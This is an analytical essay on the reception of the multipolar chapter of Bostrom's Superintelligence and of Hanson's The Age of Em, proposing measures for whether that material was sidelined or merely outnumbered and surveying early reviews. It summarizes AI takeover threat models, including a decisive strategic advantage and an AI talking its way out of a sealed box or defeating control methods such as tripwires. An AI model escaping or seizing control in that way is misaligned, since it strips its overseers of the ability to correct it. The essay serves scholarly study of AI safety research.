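# Were Early Writings on Many Competing AIs Ignored or Outnumbered? The Reception of the Multipolar Chapter of Superintelligence and of The Age of Em

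## What do Superintelligence and The Age of Em say about a world of many AIs?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) are two early books about what happens to the world once machines can do whatever human minds can do. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote mostly about a single machine that escapes human control, and gave one chapter to a world in which several such machines compete. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote his whole book about a society with many machine minds.

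Both books bear on a dispute about AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Critics say the field pictured one all-powerful machine pursuing one goal, and so neglected the dangers of many AIs at once. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes a version of this criticism. It argues that safety research has mostly tried to safeguard individual systems, on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do any task that people routinely do) will arrive as one "monolithic" system. It says the possibility that AGI might first appear in groups of cooperating agents has had "far less attention".

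Defenders of the field reply that its classic texts covered such futures years ago. Beren Millidge's essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contains support for both sides. Millidge writes that classic work on alignment almost always assumed a single AI in complete control, but also that Hanson was perhaps one of the earliest thinkers about a world of many AIs. Both claims can be true, since a book can be published without changing what anyone works on. The strength of the defenders' reply therefore depends on whether reviewers, researchers and other readers took up the two texts' pages on many AIs, and how that compares with their response to Bostrom's pages on one.

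### Takeoff, singleton and the control problem

Most of the vocabulary comes from Bostrom. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human level. A fast takeoff lasts days, and a slow one lasts decades.

The faster AI improves, the larger the lead that a given head start provides. Suppose two projects improve their AIs at the same steady rate, with one of them six months behind. If capability doubles every week, the front-runner stays 26 doublings ahead, a factor of about 67 million on whatever scale is doubling. If capability doubles every six months, the front-runner is ahead by a factor of two. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that for a head start to produce a very large lead, the doubling time has to be much shorter than the gap to the nearest rival. Millidge doubts that today's methods meet this condition, because training a successor model commonly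 takes three to six months, so a project in a close race would have time for very few rounds of self-improvement. A lead large enough for one project to take control of the world is called a *decisive strategic advantage*.

A project that used such a lead would create a *singleton*. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over the main features of its domain. The definition is broad enough to include a democratic world republic, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A singleton can also contain a wide variety of agents with their own goals, so a planet with millions of AIs under one effective authority would still be a singleton. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually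 form one.

In a *multipolar scenario*, by contrast, several powerful AIs or AI-equipped groups coexist and none controls the rest. "The multipolar chapter" is Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, titled "Multipolar scenarios".

The natural comparison is with the chapters on the *control problem*, which is the problem of how people can get a machine much more capable than themselves to do what they want. Chapter 9 covers ways of limiting what an AI can do, such as sealing it off from the world or fitting tripwires that shut it down, and ways of shaping what it wants. Chapter 10 compares an AI that only answers questions with one that carries out commands and one that acts on its own judgment. Chapter 12 is about how to get human values into a machine, and chapter 13 is about which values to choose. This report refers to these four as "the control chapters".

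### The multipolar chapter, from horses to treaties

Bostrom opens the multipolar chapter by saying that forecasting a singleton's world depends largely on knowing what the singleton wants. Forecasting a world with several powers also requires knowing how they will interact, which Bostrom uses economics and evolutionary theory to predict. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, listed the chapter's starting assumptions in *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of its first part. They are that substitutes for human workers are cheap and arrive quickly, regulation is light, and property rights hold. The wage forecasts depend on these assumptions, so the chapter describes what happens if governments mostly don't intervene.

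The multipolar chapter of *Superintelligence* begins by comparing human workers to horses. Carriages and other new equipment made horses more useful for a long time, until cars and tractors replaced them. Machines have so far mostly complemented human labor too, which pushed wages up. But once a machine can do a person's whole job, an employer has little reason to pay the person more than the machine costs to run, and that may be less than a person needs to live on.

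The income would go to the owners of capital, which would include the AIs themselves. There would be so much income that these owners could become very rich, and a small fraction of their wealth, passed on through charity or redistribution, could support people who own no capital.

Bostrom sees population growth as the problem. Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that human numbers tend to grow until they have used up any surplus, and Bostrom applies the idea to minds that exist as software. Raising a person takes decades, while copying a program takes about as long as finding hardware to run it on. If every new mind can draw on a common pool of resources, the minds most inclined to copy themselves make up more and more of each later population, and the resources per mind shrink until scarcity stops further growth. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom expects this pressure in the long run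 even without AI, which only brings it on sooner, and he sees one way to avoid it, which is to make parents endow their offspring from their own wealth.

The chapter's middle part, "Life in an algorithmic economy", describes what living in such a world might be like. Grace summarized it in *Superintelligence 18*. Biological humans might survive as "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", surrounded by medicine and machines they cannot afford. Grace thought this unlikely, because people with some capital should do well if nobody steals it or tricks them out of it and they do not multiply too fast. This is a fair objection to the picture of human poverty, but it does not address what Bostrom says about the machine minds, who would vastly outnumber the humans and whose welfare might therefore matter more.

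Digital workers might work much as slaves do, whatever their legal status, and selection might favor minds that like working this way. An employer could copy a brain emulation for one task and switch the copy off afterwards, which in a sense would make killing routine. Bostrom is unsure whether such workers would be happy. Selection would favor minds that are keen on work, and software need not suffer injuries. But nobody knows whether happiness makes a worker more productive, and in a competitive economy happiness may survive only if it does.

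Bostrom also describes losses other than suffering. Minds under this kind of pressure might hand over more and more of their thinking to outside services, until little remained of them as distinct individuals. If consciousness didn't help anyone earn a wage, unconscious systems could replace conscious ones, and Earth might hold a highly advanced civilization with nobody there to enjoy it. Evolution would not prevent these losses. Bostrom suggests that much human art exists to signal wealth and other qualities, and agents who could prove those qualities by an audit would not need the art.

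In the last part, Bostrom gives three reasons why a multipolar world might not stay multipolar. One is that there could be a second transition. If brain emulations come first and a more powerful kind of AI follows, the later AI might give its owner the decisive advantage that nobody gained in the first transition. Organizations could also grow much larger than today's, because copies of one mind can share goals, and a firm staffed by such copies has less trouble with disloyal employees. Finally, the competing powers might unite by treaty, since they would all gain from ending arms races and other wasteful contests, and advanced AI could make promises easier to check.

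This ending fits *What is a Singleton?*, which Bostrom wrote nine years earlier. It listed problems that only a singleton might be able to solve, including arms races and evolutionary pressures with terrible outcomes. Much of the multipolar chapter examines those evolutionary pressures closely. A reader could finish it quite worried about a world of many AIs and still conclude that the single AI is the case to work on, because it is the more likely end point and might solve these problems.

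The dangers in the multipolar chapter are economic and evolutionary, and they arise even if each AI does exactly what its owner wants. Bostrom says much less about what anyone should do. The open research questions Grace attached to *Superintelligence 18* included which measures would help bring about *good* multipolar outcomes, whereas the control chapters spend dozens of pages on measures for their own subject. The chapter also doesn't closely match the DeepMind charge. Tomašev and colleagues worry about networks of agents that individually lack general intelligence but acquire it together, and the nearest thing in *Superintelligence* is a short passage on "collective superintelligence" in chapter 3. So Bostrom did cover the economics of multipolar futures, but it is much less clear that he covered safety methods for them.

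### Hanson's emulation economy

*The Age of Em* describes one version of that world in detail. An *em* is a working software emulation of a particular human brain, made by scanning the brain, building a model with the same connections, and running it on a fast computer. The em has the original person's skills and mental habits. An em trained for a job can be copied a million times to create a workforce. Hanson expects ems to become cheap within perhaps a century, while other approaches to AI are still less than halfway to human ability. He also assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to make more than a limited set of tweaks to an em.

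Those last two assumptions keep the inhabitants recognizably human and rule out, for the length of the book, a machine that rewrites itself and far surpasses everyone else. When human-level software does arrive, after the em economy has doubled many times, Hanson thinks it is "quite unlikely to explode in one small place" and take over the world.

Wages in *The Age of Em* fall by the same logic as in Bostrom's chapter, but Hanson gives numbers. Once employers can choose among copies of about 1,000 different people, and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages drop to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and supporting utilities. Any em that asks for much more loses the job to a cheaper copy. Hanson was later asked to be more exact, and he replied in a blog post, *4 Age of Em Web Reviews*. The most productive tenth of American workers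 today produce at least about twice as much as the least productive tenth, and he guessed that the ratio among ems would be 1.1 or 1.2. A typical em might then have about two spare hours a day, and would probably spend most of them competing for status.

The rest of the book describes how such a society runs. Most ems descend from the thousand or so most productive originals, in "clans" of copies who trust one another more than family members do. A typical em runs at a thousand times human speed. Most ems are short-lived copies that do a few hours' work and then end or retire. Hanson expects ems to regard this as choosing not to remember part of their lives, while Bostrom, in his chapter, sees something close to casual killing. Humans can no longer earn wages, but as a group they own enough to get rich quickly. It is less certain that they will keep this wealth. Hanson concedes that their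 fate is hard to predict, since they are marginal to the em economy, and compares them to today's retirees, "who we rarely kill or steal from".

Hanson makes a social science forecast by assuming cheap ems and applying textbook results from economics and other fields, choosing whichever parameter values are most likely or simplest to analyze. Like Bostrom, he usually assumes competitive markets and little regulation. He grants that strong global coordination could keep wages up by limiting copying, but it would require intrusive surveillance that is hard to manage. Bostrom's first chapter reports Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in the farming era, and 6.3 years under industry. One more jump of that size would mean doubling about every two weeks. Bostrom tells readers not to put much weight on this pattern, but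 Hanson uses it as one of two grounds for expecting the em economy to double every few weeks.

The two books disagree about whether such a world would be bad. "I'm just trying to describe a likely scenario," Hanson told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, adding that he was not advocating it. In The Age of Em he goes a little further, judging that the em world does well by the utilitarian test of how many creatures find their lives worth living. He asks readers to consider that world from its residents' point of view before they disown these descendants. His practical advice is close to encouragement, since it includes speeding up the research that would make ems possible, as well as owning assets other than one's own labor.

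Some of the disagreement comes from the different timescales the books consider. Hanson's era may last only a year or two of calendar time, and he argues that the brain's complexity would keep ems from losing any major human capacity in that span. Bostrom's empty civilization would arise in the long run, after prolonged selection on minds that can be redesigned. A reader could accept both accounts fairly easily. But Hanson offers his material as description, so a reader who wanted a list of AI dangers from *The Age of Em* would have had to compile it.

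### The room Bostrom gave the subject

*Superintelligence* covers both multipolar scenarios and control, so a reader can compare how many pages it gives to each. The main text of the 2016 paperback is 320 pages long.

| Part of the paperback | Pages | Length | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 11, the multipolar chapter | 194–225 | 32 | 10% |
| Chapter 9, methods of control | 155–176 | 22 | 7% |
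| Chapter 10, types of AI | 177–193 | 17 | 5% |
| Chapter 12, giving an AI values | 226–255 | 30 | 9% |
| Chapter 13, choosing the values | 256–279 | 24 | 8% |
| The four control chapters together | | 93 | 29% |

Grace remarked in passing on the "small space" that *Superintelligence* gives to multipolar outcomes. The multipolar chapter is a small share of the book, but it is the third-longest of fifteen and longer than any single chapter on control, so someone reading the whole book would be unlikely to take it for an aside. About ten of its 32 pages are about the return of a singleton, and the other 22 or so are about life with many AIs.

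Which pages count as multipolar is partly a judgment call. Chapter 14 has an 11-page part on collaboration, which includes the dangers of a race between projects, where each team has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. This competition is among human teams before anyone has a superintelligence, and a reader can worry about it while expecting a single winner. Counting this part as multipolar would raise the total to 43 pages, or 13 percent. Chapter 12, by contrast, has about six pages on "institution design", the idea of arranging many emulations or AIs so that they keep one another in check.

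Page numbers also differ between editions, so a citation to "page 200" points to different material depending on the copy. In the 2014 hardcover, which Grace used, the multipolar chapter starts on page 159. By the paperback count, Bostrom wrote 2.9 pages on controlling a single AI for every page of the multipolar chapter, and readers who paid equal attention to every page would have produced about the same ratio.

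## What would separate ignored material from outnumbered material?

*Superintelligence* has almost three times as many pages on control as on multipolar scenarios, so less total attention to the multipolar chapter is weak evidence that it was neglected. How much attention each page or paper received, and why, matters more.

Material is *outnumbered* when it gets less total attention only because there is less of it, and people engage with each piece as much as with any other. Material is *sidelined* when it gets less attention than comparable material because a framing made it seem irrelevant. A *framing* is a shared picture of a problem that determines in advance which questions seem important. The framing in dispute here is the picture of one AI that maximizes a goal, or "the lone-AI picture" for short.

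The idea of framing comes mostly from research on news and politics. Entman (2015), in *Framing*, a Danish translation of a 1993 essay, describes it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them stand out in a way that favors one definition of the problem, one account of its causes, or one remedy. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that threatened 600 lives. The safer program was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as saving 200 lives, but by 22 percent when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths, which is the same outcome. Frames also work through what they leave out, and Entman warns that finding a frame in a text doesn't prove that it influenced readers. Bostrom's heavy emphasis on a single AI therefore doesn't prove that readers came away thinking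 only about single AIs.

Framing is also an easy explanation to abuse. A reference entry from AURA Lab reports that critics complain the term "sometimes covers everything and therefore explains little". Someone determined to find framing could see it in a reviewer who skips the multipolar chapter, in one who discusses and rejects it, and in one who praises it and moves on. A claim that the material was sidelined is therefore useful only if the person making it says what evidence would refute it.

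### Attention per page

A simple measure is the relative engagement rate, R:

R = (attention to multipolar material ÷ amount of it) ÷ (attention to control material ÷ amount of it)

Attention can be measured in words of review, citations or comments, and the amount of material in pages, papers or discussion posts, as long as both halves of the ratio use the same units. For example, a review might spend 1,000 words on the multipolar chapter and the four control chapters together. The multipolar chapter has 32 pages and the control chapters have 93, so equal treatment would give them about 256 and 744 words. Each would then get eight words per page, and R would be 1. If the reviewer instead gave the multipolar chapter 100 words and the control chapters 900, the rates would be about 3.1 and 9.7 words per page, and R would be about 0.32.

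If the material was only outnumbered, R should be near 1. If it was sidelined, R should be well below 1, and the dismissals should rest on the assumption of a lone AI. Both explanations would fail if R were 0.3 but the reviewers had all argued that Bostrom's economics was wrong.

What counts as "well below" 1 depends partly on how one sorts the pages. Counting the borderline pages in chapters 12 and 14 as multipolar would lower an R of 1 to about 0.6 if readers had written nothing about those pages. Excluding the multipolar chapter's last ten pages, on the return of a singleton, would raise an R of 1 to about 1.45 if readers had written only about the rest of the chapter. Sorting decisions like these could easily explain an R of 0.7, but could less easily explain one below about 0.5.

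A single review is also too short to provide much evidence. Suppose a reviewer picks five points to discuss, and every page in the five chapters is equally likely to supply one. There is a 23 percent chance that none of the five comes from the multipolar chapter. If ten such reviews were independent, the chance that all of them would omit the chapter is below one in a million. But real reviewers read one another and the publisher's summary, so ten reviews that omit the chapter might reflect two or three people's decisions about what the book was about.

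The stated reasons also need a rule, because "there will only be one AI that matters" can be a conclusion or an assumption. Bostrom argued at length that a singleton was likely. A reader who weighed those arguments, agreed with them and gave the multipolar chapter little time was judging the evidence, perhaps wrongly, rather than adopting a framing. The rule should separate readers who argue for a single winner from readers who take one for granted. Some remarks will be too brief to sort and should be counted separately.

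### Two cases from other fields

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, documented a very clear case of neglect. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected 242 papers that discussed whether beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, accumulates in and damages muscle in patients with inclusion body myositis. Ten of the papers had original data on the question. The four that supported the claim received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these data, and the six that weakened or contradicted it received 6 percent. This is about 50 citations per supportive paper and two per critical paper, equivalent to an R of roughly 0.04.

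The authors' reputation doesn't explain the gap, because the same laboratory produced all four supportive papers and two of the neglected ones. The bias was therefore against the content. A comparison within *Superintelligence* also holds reputation constant, since the multipolar and control chapters share an author, a publisher and a cover. *The Age of Em* is almost all multipolar material, so one would have to compare it with somebody else's book, and differences in fame, style and subject would affect the result.

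Greenberg also found that nobody had rebutted the critical data, which "were just ignored". This is a problem for a test that relies on stated reasons, because people who ignore something completely may never say why. But the silence Greenberg found was unusually strong evidence, because anyone who claimed that the protein damages muscle had a duty to address contrary measurements. The reviewer of a 320-page book has no such duty to mention every chapter. A low R with no stated reasons is therefore best treated as neglect of unknown cause, although this rule will miss some real sidelining.

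Raw counts can also mislead because people sometimes cite a work for the opposite of what it found. One of the critical papers found neither beta amyloid nor the larger protein it comes from in three of five patients, but three later papers cited its data as confirming the claim. Similarly, an author could cite the closing pages of Bostrom's chapter to support the view that one AI will end up in charge, and a simple count would record this as attention to multipolar scenarios.

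The usual remedy is to read the sentences around a citation. The information scientist Henry Small argued in 1978 that researchers often use a highly cited document as a symbol for one idea, and he found that chemists largely agreed on which idea went with which document. Bornmann, Wray and Haunschild built a counting method on Small's argument in *Citation concept analysis (CCA)* (2019). They list a book's main concepts, choose search terms for each, and count how often the terms appear in sentences that cite the book.

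Their results are a reason not to treat a low R as proof of sidelining. They applied the method to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, which introduced several linked ideas, including normal science, anomalies and scientific revolutions. "Paradigm" accounted for more than 80 percent of the concept-related citations in every discipline and throughout the period. Kuhn's other ideas all had low engagement rates, and it would be odd to conclude that a framing had suppressed each of them. Readers of a famous book tend to take one idea from it. *Superintelligence* may have become known as the book about a machine that escapes control, in which case most of its other contents would have received little attention too.

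One check is to compare the multipolar chapter with each control chapter separately. If chapter 10, on types of AI, or chapter 13, on choosing values, did as badly as the multipolar chapter, readers probably concentrated on one or two famous ideas. If all four control chapters did well and the multipolar chapter did badly, the neglect had something to do with its subject. This check isn't perfect, because a framing can also spread when a book becomes a symbol for one idea.

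### Three rival explanations

Readers may have considered the material and rejected it on the merits. Grace's doubt that people with capital would end up poor is a small example. Rejection doesn't have to produce a low R at first, because criticism takes up as many words as praise. Attention would fall later, once people thought the question was closed. Evidence of rejection would be objections to particular steps, such as Bostrom's forecasts about wages or population growth.

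Others may have doubted a separate premise, most obviously brain emulation. Hanson's book depends on it completely, but the multipolar chapter depends on it only in part, since the comparison between workers and horses holds for any machine that can do a whole job cheaply. A reader who thinks nobody will emulate a brain this century has a good reason to skip *The Age of Em* and Bostrom's passages about copying emulated workers, but not his pages on wages and capital. Doubts about emulation should therefore have produced an uneven response to the chapter, and if readers neglected all of it equally, those doubts were probably not the cause.

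The remaining possibility is that an idea spreads through a field that no longer cites its source. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". In his account, people who use an idea know at first where it came from, but stop citing the source because they assume their readers know it too. Newcomers then credit whoever taught them the idea. If this happened to Bostrom's and Hanson's ideas, a low citation count would be a sign of success.

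*Robert Merton and the History of Focus Groups* (Morgan 2021) shows how to test a claim of obliteration by incorporation, by checking whether the share of users who cite the source starts high and then falls. Merton helped invent the focus group in the 1940s, and later suggested that obliteration by incorporation might explain why so few social scientists knew this. But his writings on the method drew a steady four or so citations a year for forty years and then rose sharply after 1990, so their citations did not start high and fall. The pattern does fit the textbooks that revived the method. In the earliest five-year period Morgan examined, over 70 percent of articles that mentioned focus groups cited one of these textbooks, and by the latest period fewer than 25 percent did.

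Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, looked for the same thing on a much larger scale. They used machine learning to find papers that mention a discovery by its usual name without citing the work that introduced it. Across 343 topics in physics, they found about as many of these hidden citations as explicit ones. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation had 8.8 hidden citations for every explicit one. They also found that the more often papers discuss a topic, the less likely each one is to cite the source.

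These results would help a defender of the two texts only if the texts were already openly cited often and had a phrase that experts connect with a single source. Works that acquired hidden citations had about 434 open ones on average, compared with 1.4 for physics papers generally. Hanson's "em" meets the second condition fairly well, though a two-letter word is awkward to search for. "Multipolar" does not, because scholars of international relations had long used it for a world with several great powers. An author who writes about "multipolar AI" might have taken the word from Bostrom, from a politics course, or from neither. Ideas can spread without a distinctive phrase, but then someone has to trace them by reading.

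### What each explanation predicts

No single sign separates all five explanations, but their predictions differ enough that several signs together could.

| Sign | Outnumbering | Sidelining | Rejection on the merits | Doubt about emulation | Uptake without credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement rate | R near 1 | R well below 1 | Any value at first, low later | Low for pages on ems, near 1 for pages on wages | High at first, then falling |
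| Stated reasons | None in particular | Readers take a single AI for granted | Readers dispute the arguments themselves | Readers call ems impossible or too distant | Readers treat the ideas as common knowledge |
| Rediscovery without citation | No more common than for control ideas | Common, and authors present the ideas as new | Rare | The ideas return without ems | Common, but authors cite works that cite the source |
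| Who engages | All groups at similar rates | Outsiders more than AI safety readers | People who know the economics, often as critics | People who take emulation seriously | Early readers cite the source and later ones don't |
| When the lone-AI picture weakens | R stays near 1 | R rises | Little change | Little change | Little change in citations |

Rediscovery is the easiest sign to misread, since later authors who don't cite Bostrom may have absorbed the ideas secondhand or worked them out alone. In 1984, for example, Morgan and a coauthor introduced focus groups to social scientists as a "new method" and credited marketing researchers, until Merton corrected them. Reference lists can help distinguish secondhand influence from independent discovery. Meng and colleagues found that, for most of the topics they traced, around 60 percent of hidden citations came from papers that cited another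 work that cited the original, while the share for randomly chosen references was negligible. But AI safety is a far smaller field than physics, and many of its papers are probably within two citation steps of *Superintelligence* whatever their subject, so the proper baseline would be AI safety papers on unrelated topics.

Who engages with the material is a sign with a similar weakness. If economists wrote more about the multipolar chapter than AI safety readers did, it could be because economists didn't share the lone-AI picture, or because the chapter is full of economics, which they know how to write about.

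If the lone-AI picture was holding attention down, attention should rise once people stop believing it, so what happens then might seem decisive. Research on "sleeping beauties", papers that go unnoticed for years and then become widely cited, gives some idea of what to expect. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) scores a paper by drawing a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. For each year up to that peak, the method subtracts the actual number of citations from the line's value, then divides the result by the actual number, or by one if there were none. The score is the sum of these yearly results. A paper with no citations for ten years and 20 in the next would score 90, while one that climbed steadily to the same peak would score zero.

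They applied this to 22 million papers and found a continuous range of delay, with no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Many of the extreme cases became influential more than 50 years after publication, often in a different discipline. *Superintelligence* came out twelve years ago, so it is early to conclude that its multipolar chapter will never be revived, and a search confined to AI safety could miss a revival. But van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports that a paper's chance of waking from a deep sleep drops rapidly the longer it sleeps. Most neglected work stays neglected, whatever the original reason, so the absence of a revival would be only weak evidence against the lone-AI picture having caused the neglect.

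A revival of interest would be ambiguous too. Ke and colleagues noticed that the physics papers with the most delayed recognition clustered in a few topics. They suggested that a "premature" topic can fail to attract attention even when its authors are already eminent, as with Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's paper on quantum mechanics. The topic of worlds with many AIs may have been premature in 2014, when nobody had capable AI agents to run experiments on. Interest might then rise because researchers have something to study, at about the same time as the lone-AI picture loses influence for other reasons. The dates would not separate these causes, but researchers' accounts of why they took up the subject might.

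There is also a risk of circular reasoning if the only evidence that the framing weakened is that more people now write about many AIs. Interviews can supply independent evidence. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 experts, many of whom held the "traditional" view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. The interviewers found more disagreement with standard views than they had expected. But the interviews describe opinion in 2024, and a person can fear a takeover without picturing only one machine. Comparable interviews from around 2015 would be more useful.

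### When the framing reduces the supply

The hardest problem is that a framing can affect how much people write. R divides attention by the amount of material, so it doesn't account for this effect.

Suppose researchers write 100 papers on controlling one AI and 20 on many AIs, but would have written 80 on many AIs if the lone-AI framing hadn't discouraged them. Every paper gets ten citations, so the control papers receive 1,000 and the multipolar papers 200. R is exactly 1, which the test classifies as pure outnumbering, yet the framing accounts for 600 of the 800 citations separating the two subjects. The framing could even push R above 1, since the researchers who still wrote about many AIs might be the most committed and have written better papers. An R near 1 therefore shows that readers treated the existing material fairly, but not whether the framing kept more from being written. The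 same limit applies to *Superintelligence*, because dividing by pages takes for granted how much space Bostrom gave each subject.

In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the title term for research that is unfunded, incomplete or generally ignored, but that outside groups consider worth doing. They draw on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, who noted that scientists' theoretical commitments can lead them to class a known gap as not worth studying. Critics then see an important unanswered question where researchers in the field see a poor use of time. Calling something undone science already partly takes the critics' side, so the term can't settle whether the field was wrong.

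One case that Frickel and colleagues discuss resembles the dispute over AI quite closely. North American regulators assessed chlorinated chemicals one at a time and restricted a substance once someone had shown it to be harmful. Greenpeace and a binational advisory commission argued that regulators should treat the whole class as suspect, because nobody could test the many thousands of substances and their mixtures individually. Whether each side assessed single substances or the whole class determined which research it thought necessary. Frickel and colleagues suggest that people working within the dominant approach can miss important gaps of this kind until a challenger points them out. In their DeepMind paper, Tomašev and colleagues make a similar complaint about research that safeguards AI systems one by one.

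A shortage can also sustain itself. Entman describes the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991, when news coverage presented a choice between immediate war and sanctions probably followed by war. Journalists didn't consider proposals for negotiation newsworthy, so the proposals won few supporters and politicians felt no pressure to discuss them. Something similar could happen in a research field. If a topic has few papers, newcomers have little to build on, so papers stay scarce even after the original reason for the shortage has gone.

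Finding out whether this happened to multipolar work requires looking at decisions made before publication. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* helps locate those decisions. It identifies four sites that sustain the AI safety community: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Any of them could have passed on the lone-AI picture or a broader one.

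Funding calls and prize rules are the easiest evidence to check because they are written down. A call that defined the problem as keeping one system under control would suggest that funders reduced the supply of multipolar work. Records of applications would be better evidence. If funders rejected multipolar proposals more often than control proposals of similar quality, and said that the subject was irrelevant, they would have sidelined the work before publication. If they invited such proposals and hardly anyone applied, the funders would not be responsible, although potential applicants might still have learned elsewhere to think of the problem as controlling one system.

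Advice to newcomers could matter as much as money. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports a 2023 survey in which 60 percent of respondents named a program or organization funded by Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, among the four main influences on their careers, and a quarter named university groups. The funder ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, so the sample probably leans toward people it had reached. The figures also concern careers in general, so they don't show which part of AI safety people went on to study. Reading lists, course outlines and lists of suggested projects from 2014 onward would be more informative. One could apply R to them by checking whether groups that assigned *Superintelligence* left out the multipolar chapter more often than its other chapters.

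Abandoned projects are the most direct evidence and the hardest to collect. For one of the studies in *Undone Science*, Joanna Kempner and coworkers interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work they had decided not to do. Formal rules accounted for only part of it. More often the researchers described unwritten limits, which they had learned when someone rebuked them or a colleague, and some had dropped topics as a result. A field's agenda can change in this way with hardly any change in funding, so grant records alone would not show it. The pressures in that study included threats from animal rights activists, which are much more severe than a supervisor's remark that a topic is not the real problem, but the same method would work here. Interviewers could ask people who considered multipolar topics around 2015 what they proposed, whom they asked, and why they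 stopped. Some would probably say that they had no idea how to make progress, which would suggest that they stopped because the subject was hard more than because of how the problem was framed.

Other disciplines offer a further check. Economists, and computer scientists who study systems of interacting programs, had no particular reason to share the lone-AI picture. If they too wrote little about economies of human-level machines in the years after 2014, something besides AI safety's framing probably limited the amount of writing, perhaps a sense that such machines were too far off to be worth modeling. If they wrote a good deal while AI safety researchers wrote almost nothing, that would greatly strengthen the case that the framing limited it.

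## What did reviewers of Superintelligence say about its multipolar chapter?

Reviews are some of the earliest evidence of what readers took from *Superintelligence*. They are also fairly easy to measure, because reviewers have limited space and must choose what to cover.

A rough word count is possible for seven reviews: two in academic journals, four in magazines and one on a blog. The count includes every sentence on the subject of the multipolar chapter or the four control chapters, whether the reviewer was summarizing Bostrom or arguing with him. It excludes sentences about takeoff and about chapters 7 and 8, which cover what an AI would want and how that could end in disaster. Another person would get somewhat different numbers, mainly because it is hard to say where a discussion of an AI's goals becomes a discussion of controlling them.

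Four of the seven reviewers mention a world of many AIs. None of them spends more than 37 words on it.

### Four brief mentions

The philosopher Paul Thorn gives the most complete summary of the book in *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence* (2015), a review in *Minds and Machines*. He covers all fifteen chapters and gives the multipolar chapter one 35-word sentence. He writes that Bostrom discusses the possible effects on humanity if several superintelligent beings exist and none becomes dominant, but he doesn't say what those effects are or mention wages, copying or population growth.

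He also takes the chapter out of order. The sentence comes directly after his account of chapters 5 and 6, on whether one AI will pull ahead of the others, and begins "If we jump ahead to Chapter 11". Later he goes straight from chapters 9 and 10 to chapters 12 and 13. This order is sensible for a summary, since the multipolar chapter interrupts Bostrom's discussion of control, but it makes the chapter look like a note on an alternative that the rest of the book doesn't pursue.

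Thorn summarizes the control chapters in about 310 words, then spends roughly 530 more on one problem they raise, how to give a machine sound standards for deciding what to believe. Bostrom thought this might be easier than giving it good goals. He reasoned that two agents that start with modestly different assumptions, and revise them by the rules of probability, will end up with much the same beliefs if they see enough varied evidence. Thorn replies that somebody first has to decide what the machine should accept as evidence.

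Thorn gives four other chapters slightly less space than the multipolar chapter. Chapters 5 and 6 share 54 words, and chapters 14 and 15 share 64, so the multipolar chapter's short treatment is not evidence that Thorn singled it out. Chapters 5 and 6 contain much of Bostrom's case that one AI could take over the world, and a reviewer mainly interested in that scenario would probably have given them more space. Thorn concentrates on goals, values and knowledge, which are a philosopher's subjects.

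Ronald Bailey was more openly dismissive in his 2014 review for Reason, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* He writes that Bostrom, "as an aside," explores a future in which billions of enslaved brain emulations compete economically with human beings, and adds that the results make Malthus look like an optimist. Bailey spends two sentences on this, 37 words in total, compared with about 360 words on controlling an AI. The longer passage explains why an AI might talk its way out of a sealed box, how an order to maximize pleasure could produce vats of drugged brain circuits, and why Bostrom would prefer to tell an AI to do what people would have wanted after long thought.

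The chapter Bailey treats as an "aside" is the third-longest in the book. He mentions it while explaining brain emulation as a route to superintelligence, so his readers wouldn't learn that Bostrom's argument about wages applies to any machine that can do a whole job cheaply. This is a little surprising in a libertarian magazine, where one might expect some interest in a chapter about markets, property and light regulation.

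The other two mentions are even shorter. Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* compares Bostrom's scenarios to religious disputes about the end times. It names two key questions, how fast superintelligence will emerge and "whether one intelligence will come to dominate or many will share power", but never returns to the second. Its joke about what the transition would do to pension schemes may come from the multipolar chapter's pages on capital and income. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015), the neuroscientist Christof Koch asks whether there will be many AIs or "a single malevolent one", then turns to what "an all-consuming machine intelligence" would do to us. Both reviewers could have taken the question of one AI or many from chapter 5, so these mentions are weak evidence of attention to the multipolar chapter.

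### Reviews that leave the chapter out

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Miles Brundage (2015), then at Arizona State University, considered it quite possible that no single AI would win. He based this on Hanson's doubt that one project could improve far faster than the rest of the world, Grace's finding of surprisingly little evidence that a technology's funding is strongly linked to its later progress, and a suggestion by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that machines might run into a wall of complexity.

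Brundage writes that "even if one dominant superintelligence does not rapidly arise," Bostrom has useful things to say about designing less powerful AI systems to be ethical. This advice would lead readers who expect several AIs to the control chapters, although Bostrom had written a whole chapter about that scenario.

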